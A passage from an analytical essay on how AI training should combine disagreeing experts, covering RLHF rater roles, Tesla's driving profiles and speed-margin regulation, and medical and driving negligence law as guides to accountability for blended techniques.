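Whether averaging is appropriate also depends on why the developer asked the raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for them. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that the designers have reason to follow their decision because of who the raters are, even if the designers disagree.

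| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the ratings | What to do with a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | Usually take the majority and treat dissent as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | See whether raters agree | A majority can be defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
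| Authority | A random or representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Decide what is fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

Suppose one physician favours surgery for appendicitis and another favours antibiotics. If their job is to rate answers as the designers would, and the designers want the chatbot to present both options, each physician makes a mistake when she marks down an answer for including the other's treatment. The designers can overrule both physicians, and averaging out their disagreement loses nothing the designers wanted.

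If the physicians are there to supply evidence, asking more of them can help when they disagree about a fact, such as how often appendicitis returns after antibiotics. If each is right 60% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of 101 physicians is right about 98% of the time. Physicians who trained together or read the same flawed trial don't make independent mistakes. But if they agree on the figures and disagree about whether avoiding an operation is worth the risk of a recurrence, asking more physicians won't reveal the correct treatment. The percentages of physicians favoring each treatment would still describe medical opinion accurately, which a patient might want to know.

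Neither physician has authority in Coyne's sense, which requires a group chosen to represent the population. Developers choose physicians for their expertise. A representative panel of patients would have a better claim to decide how to weigh an operation against a recurrence. For a single patient, a simpler solution is for the chatbot to explain both treatments and ask her which outcome she would rather avoid.

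Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions and giving each to the people suited to answer it. Here, physicians could check the stated risks, patients could judge which outcomes matter, and the company could decide how cautious the chatbot should sound. A single question such as "Which answer is better?" combines all three judgments, and the reward model cannot separate them afterwards.

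Mixing roles can also defeat the purpose of asking experts. An early RLHF project at OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. This made sense because the researchers said openly that they were training the model on their own preferences. A company that recruited physicians as independent experts and then dropped those who disagreed with its staff would learn little from the rest. Coyne warns that such a company could appear to pass responsibility for harmful answers to its raters while keeping most of the control.

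## Deployed systems, regulators and responsibility for a blended technique

Tesla sells cars that let the driver choose a driving style. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Tesla's American manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles.

| Profile | What the car does |
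|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | Drives at "normal speed" and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than in Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The profiles resemble conditioning, because a single product takes a style as an input. But the manual describes only what the car does in each profile, not whether Hurry comes from recordings of drivers in a hurry, a reward with more weight on speed, or a number that an engineer raised by hand. Any of these could produce the behaviour in the table.

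Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's safety case to European regulators, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators have also driven nearly two million miles in Europe to collect what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data. The description of the network doesn't explain how Tesla decides which driving is high quality, or what it does when two good drivers differ. The profiles are therefore useful evidence about selling style as a choice, but not evidence for or against any of the three learning methods.

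### The recall of the rolling stop

An earlier version of the software had three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs reported that the last two allowed a rolling stop, in which the car passes a stop sign without halting. According to Consumer Reports, the car could roll through at up to 5.6 mph if visibility was clear, every road into the junction had a speed limit below 30 mph, and the car detected no other vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles. Such exact thresholds suggest that engineers wrote the rule, rather than that a network copied it from human drivers, who often do the same.

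Tesla released the function to a small group of users in October 2020, according to its filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022)). Tesla and the regulator met twice in January 2022, and Tesla decided on 20 January to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, by NHTSA's count. Tesla knew of no crashes, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that "there were no safety issues", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reported. Tesla nevertheless declared a safety defect in its letter to owners, *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*.

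Breaking the rule about stop signs was enough to require the recall. No accident or inquiry into where the behaviour came from was needed, and it made no difference that drivers had chosen the profile. A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software. Fortune (2023) reported that the reasons included incomplete stops, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits. Disabling one optional function had evidently not removed every incomplete stop.

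### "Mad Max" and the supervising driver

Tesla introduced the Mad Max profile in October 2025. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, and the driver is responsible for the speed at all times. But the same update took away some of the driver's direct control over speed, because the steering-wheel control now selected a profile instead of setting a precise margin over the limit.

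NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile. Shepardson's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* quotes the agency: "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". But the agency was also investigating the software. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes an inquiry into traffic violations, opened earlier that month and covering about 2.88 million Teslas. The inquiry began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a car went through a red light and then crashed.

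The inquiry concerns FSD as a whole, so those figures do not measure the risk of Mad Max. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA set out to assess how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February. In March, Electrek reported that the inquiry was still open, as were two others, one into the software's performance in poor visibility and one into Tesla's crash reporting.

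The Mad Max profile remains in the American manual and in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for Mexico. The Driven lists only the other four profiles in the version that reached Australia in June 2026. So Tesla decides which driving styles are available to drivers in each country.

Responsibility can't fall on the driver when a car has none. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which operate with an automated driving system, speed in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency had no reports of crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is right, nobody in the car chose the speed or could be expected to correct it.

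### Ten per cent over the limit

Tesla doesn't offer the five American profiles in Europe. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for the Dutch market describes two other functions. Speed Offset lets the driver set the maximum speed a fixed percentage above the detected limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the maximum to what the cameras show. The manual again makes the driver responsible for the speed.

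The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. EU-wide approval requires the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The Swedish Transport Administration urged a vote against approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to speed, arguing that systematic speeding by automated systems would undermine the law and the expected safety benefits. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Estonia and Denmark had allowed the system and that officials in both countries pointed to the driver's responsibility.

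Tesla defended Contextual Max Speed by comparing its cars with surrounding traffic. In 680 recordings in which a Tesla was exceeding the detected limit, it was at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles 98% of the time. This doesn't show that the traffic was driving at a safe speed. If the limit is 50 km/h and three nearby cars travel at 58, 60 and 62, a Tesla doing 60 matches the median while exceeding the limit by 20%. In effect, the function pools whichever drivers are nearby, competent or not. The recordings also came from Tesla's engineering fleet and always included another vehicle, so they provide no evidence about empty roads.

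The Finnish regulator Traficom describes a narrower purpose, which is to follow other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. That is easier to defend, since a car that has misread a sign may do better by following the cars around it. But in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked governments to reject both functions.

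In October the German transport ministry backed approval with a cap of 10% over the speed limit. It accepted that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. RDW then approved reducing the European margin from 50% to 10%, Afonso (2026) reported on 3 November in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the highest permitted speed from 75 to 55 km/h.

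The cap works only if the car has the right speed limit. The Belgian test found wrong limits in 90% of 30 km/h zones. A car that read 30 as 50 could have driven at 55 km/h, 83% over the real limit, and stayed within a 10% margin.

The member states have not yet decided. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote and notes that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. If the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it end too. The vote also affects other manufacturers because, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, authorisation would oblige the European Commission to propose changes to the general rules for such systems. ETSC also complains that other road users' representatives have no formal say,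 because the committee meets in private.

### How medical law treats competent disagreement

Tesla's critics could point to a speed limit, but surgery often has no such rule, and courts have had to decide what to do when competent doctors disagree.

The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had given him no muscle relaxant and had not fully restrained him, and doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that work accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984), the House of Lords added that a judge cannot find negligence merely because he prefers one respectable body of opinion to another.

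*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this deference. A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords held that expert support must have a logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion, and a court can reject their view if they haven't. The judges expected this to be rare, and they ruled against the boy's family.

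Some American states have a similar defence called "two schools of thought". In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet while operating on his leg. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow a course of treatment that a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals advocate, but it set no figure. The defence might therefore fail in Pennsylvania for an excellent technique with only three practitioners, while in England a small body of practitioners can be enough if it is responsible and its reasoning is sound.

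These rules come close to the working test for legitimate disagreement, except in how they treat outcomes. A court may excuse a doctor whose technique later proves inferior if responsible doctors supported it at the time. A robot's developer can update the machine when the evidence changes, so experts' acceptance of a technique when the data was collected would be a weak excuse for still using it years later.

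Legal scholars have mostly studied the liability of doctors who use AI systems. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that American law protects doctors who follow the standard of care, which encourages them to use AI to confirm standard decisions and to ignore it when it recommends something unusual. A recommendation from a recognised minority school should be less risky for the doctor than a blend that belongs to no school. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (2020), Smith and Fotheringham conclude that under English law the clinician would probably be liable for a system's faulty output. They consider this unfair and argue that software developers should also owe patients a duty of care, or that the parties should share the risk through insurance.

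### The careful and competent driver

Driving law gives less weight to rival schools of technique. English courts hold every driver to one objective standard, and in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) the Court of Appeal applied it even to a learner. A driver who rolls through a stop sign can't defend it by showing that a responsible body of motorists does the same. The standard still allows different styles within the rules, since a careful driver may follow the car ahead at 2 seconds or at 3.

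The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adapts this standard to self-driving cars. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so pooling a representative sample of recorded drivers would not be enough by itself to meet it.

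The standard concerns the level of safety, so a car could meet it with a technique that no human driver uses. The Act also requires an authorised car to be able to travel legally, which it defines as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This allows some risk of an offence, but a car designed to routinely exceed the speed limit would be difficult to reconcile with it.

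The principles were still at an early stage when the Department for Transport called for evidence on them in summer 2025. At the time, it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Until the principles define how to measure a careful and competent driver, the phrase leaves a lot open, including whether a car must match such drivers in every situation or only on average.

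Under the Act, each self-driving car has an authorised entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control. FSD would not qualify as self-driving in its present form, because it relies on a person watching the road.

### Can anybody give reasons for a blend?

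The main accountability argument against pooling is that a named expert can explain her technique, while a pooled policy may follow one that no expert uses or would defend. Suppose a surgical robot learned from some obstetricians who use sharp entry and others who use blunt entry, and a patient is injured. If a court applied the *Bolam* test to the robot's actions, the outcome would depend on how the developer had combined the obstetricians' recordings.

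| What the robot did | Who could defend it |
|---|---|
| Sharp entry, learned from one group of surgeons | Surgeons who use sharp entry |
| Sharp entry, after a random choice between the two | The same surgeons, though they may object to the random choice |
| A half-and-half entry | Only experts willing to defend a technique they don't use |
| One surgeon's opening followed by another's way of closing | Experts can defend each step, but perhaps not the combination |

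Choosing a surgical technique at random can be reasonable when nobody knows which is better, and the CORONIS trial allocated techniques at random for this reason. But a trial has ethical review, consent and a plan to learn from the results, and a robot that chooses a technique at random for each patient may operate without any of these.

The argument against the half-and-half entry is strong but not conclusive. *Bolam* requires a responsible body of doctors to accept a practice as proper, and they could accept one they had never performed. Every new operation starts with few practitioners. A developer could test the blend on artificial tissue, show it to surgeons from both schools and ask them to weigh its risks. If they approved it for good reasons, it would hardly matter that the blend came from an average. In the earlier three-action example, both camps preferred the compromise to a coin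 flip between their favourites. But the developer cannot treat the surgeons' approval of the two original techniques as approval of the blend.

A named expert's stated reasons are also not fully reliable. People can come up with reasons for their habits after the fact, and surgeons' notes recorded the critical view of safety far more often than reviewers found it on video. Even an honest reason may not apply to another patient. If a surgeon made a cut because she found scar tissue, her reason doesn't justify a robot making the same cut in a patient without scarring. An investigator who knows who demonstrated the technique can ask her about it, but she can explain only the operation she performed.

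If a hospital's robot learns from Dr Smith's recordings and offers "Dr Smith's technique", an injured patient might blame Dr Smith for an operation she never saw. Surgeons who fear this could insist on anonymity before they hand over recordings. The developer would then lose the record of who performed each operation, and that record makes conditioning on the surgeon easier to explain.

A supervised car raises a different problem because the driver has to answer for how the car behaves. Tesla's manual tells drivers never to predict when the car will stop or continue at a junction, and warns that its behaviour may appear inconsistent. A driver can explain why she chose the Hurry setting and why she didn't brake, but not why the car pulled out when it did.

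### The developer answers for the product

One reply is that injured people don't need to know whose technique a machine used, because the company that sells the machine is responsible for it. Tesla's rolling-stop recall supports this, since the company had to fix the cars whether the behaviour came from a programmer, a demonstrator or an average of thousands of drivers.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anybody was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Poor training records could therefore weaken the developer's case as well as the claimant's.

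By contrast, Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that once automated systems are safer than people, courts should judge a computer's act as they would a person's, and hold the supplier liable only if the act was negligent. The computer's design would matter less. A court could then accept a blended technique without an expert to explain it, provided that a reasonable person might have acted the same way.

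Manufacturers are less fully liable for a product when a person supervises the machine. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. The driver had been looking for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. So a court can divide the blame even if a regulator has said the driver is "fully responsible". In another fatal crash, in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

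Offering several driving styles could make a company easier to sue. In many American states, a claimant who alleges a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If a car using the Mad Max profile hits somebody and would have stopped using Chill, the claimant can cite Chill as an alternative the company already offers. The company can answer that the driver chose the faster profile, but the company still made that profile available.

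Liability also works slowly and depends on somebody noticing the harm. A patient with an unusual scar may never learn that the robot used a technique nobody had tested. Compensation after an injury doesn't give her the explanation she might have wanted before agreeing to the operation.

### What an audit of outcomes can find

A second reply is that results matter more than reasons. If a blended technique injures fewer people than any expert does, requiring a named person to defend it could lead to more deaths. Regulators can measure the results. RDW drew on 1.8 million km of European driving and more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and it requires Tesla to report monthly instead of the usual once a year. RDW reported in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents.

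That distance is long enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. At roughly five deaths per billion kilometres, about the usual rate on Dutch roads, 24 million km of driving would result in 0.12 deaths on average. A system could be several times as deadly as ordinary driving and still cause no deaths over that distance.

An audit can also miss a dangerous driving style if it only checks the fleet average. Suppose a company's cars usually crash half as often as human drivers, but a fast profile, used for 5% of the distance, triples that rate. The fleet's crash rate is then 55% of the human rate ($0.95\times0.5+0.05\times1.5=0.55$), even though cars in the fast profile crash 50% more often than human drivers. Auditors would need separate figures for each profile to find this. In its safety case, Tesla divides its fleet-wide crash figures by type of road, type of control and period, and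 acknowledges that they do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Drivers may also choose a fast profile on easier roads, so a comparison between profiles would need to account for where each is used.

Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's methods for Reuters concluded that its studies couldn't support its claims (Claims Journal, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, 2026). They objected that the European study compared professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually, and covered too few miles with FSD to compare crash rates. Tesla instead used measures such as hard braking, honking and indicator use, some of which they considered poor signs of danger.

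Outsiders have little chance to repeat the analysis. RDW cannot always disclose what it knows, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with redacted federal records in the United States. An audit can replace an explanation only if the auditor has the data and other people have some reason to trust the auditor.

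Regulators can also test behaviour without waiting for crashes. NHTSA is working on a list of "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency hopes to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term. Such a test could detect a car that rolls through stop signs, but it would be less useful for a blended surgical technique whose harm appears years later, as the blocked bowels did after gastric bypass.

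### What the three methods leave on record

The choice between pooling, clustering and conditioning affects what an investigator can find out, provided that the developer keeps the records.

| Method | What the records can show | Who chooses the style | What may remain unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Everyone who contributed, and the rule for combining them | The engineers, often without meaning to, through the data they collect | Whether any expert would have done the same |
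| Clustering | Which group's reward the machine used, and whose recordings shaped it | Whoever assigns a group to the task | Why the group's members work that way |
| Conditioning | Which person or style the machine was set to follow | The user, the owner or the developer's default | Whether that person would have done the same in this case |

A developer who pools experts' recordings can keep each one labeled with the expert's name, and later train a separate model for each expert to see which of them would have acted as the machine did. These models only give estimates, and the developer can't train them after removing the names.

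The labels in the other two methods can mislead. Clustering may have put a surgeon in a group with a probability of only 0.77, or created the group because a feature was missing. A style code that a network learned on its own has no name. With the robot method ACT, the record would show a style variable of zero for every run. An investigator would need the group probabilities, the features and the demonstrations behind the code, as well as the label.

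A log entry that reads "Hurry" helps divide responsibility between the driver and the company because it records what she asked for, but it doesn't identify whose driving the company used to define the word.

### Who chooses and who gets hurt

A patient bears most of the risk of her surgeon's technique and has some say in it. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors have had to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable using their professional judgement, subject to the *Bolam* test. If the same rules applied to a robot that could use either entry, a surgeon who considered both reasonable would have to discuss them with the patient. Conditioning would make that conversation possible because the robot could then use the entry the patient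 chose, whereas a pooled robot can use only one technique or picks one at random.

The person who selects a driving style shares the risk with people who had no part in the choice. For example, a pedestrian might step out 26 m ahead of a car in a 50 km/h zone. As before, we assume a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 m/s².

| Speed of the car | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
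|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 25.9 m | 0 (stops just short) |
| 55 km/h (10% over) | 29.9 m | 28 km/h |
| 75 km/h (50% over) | 48.0 m | 67 km/h |

The extra 5 km/h saves the driver a little time but turns the pedestrian's near miss into a collision. Many passengers prefer a car that drives more cautiously than they do, so some may choose slower profiles, but a pedestrian can't rely on that. The German ministry's point about traffic flow deserves some weight, since a car that moves much more slowly than those around it can cause dangerous overtaking. But that point concerns the benefit to everyone on the road, so it supports a margin that depends on traffic rather than a fixed one chosen by each driver.

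A driver can reasonably choose how gently her car accelerates, or whether it takes an earlier gap that is still safe. The minimum gap and the maximum speed affect other people, so somebody with authority over the road has to set them, rather than a program learning them from demonstrations. In Europe, a committee of national officials now holds that authority and may vote on Tesla's 10% margin within two weeks.
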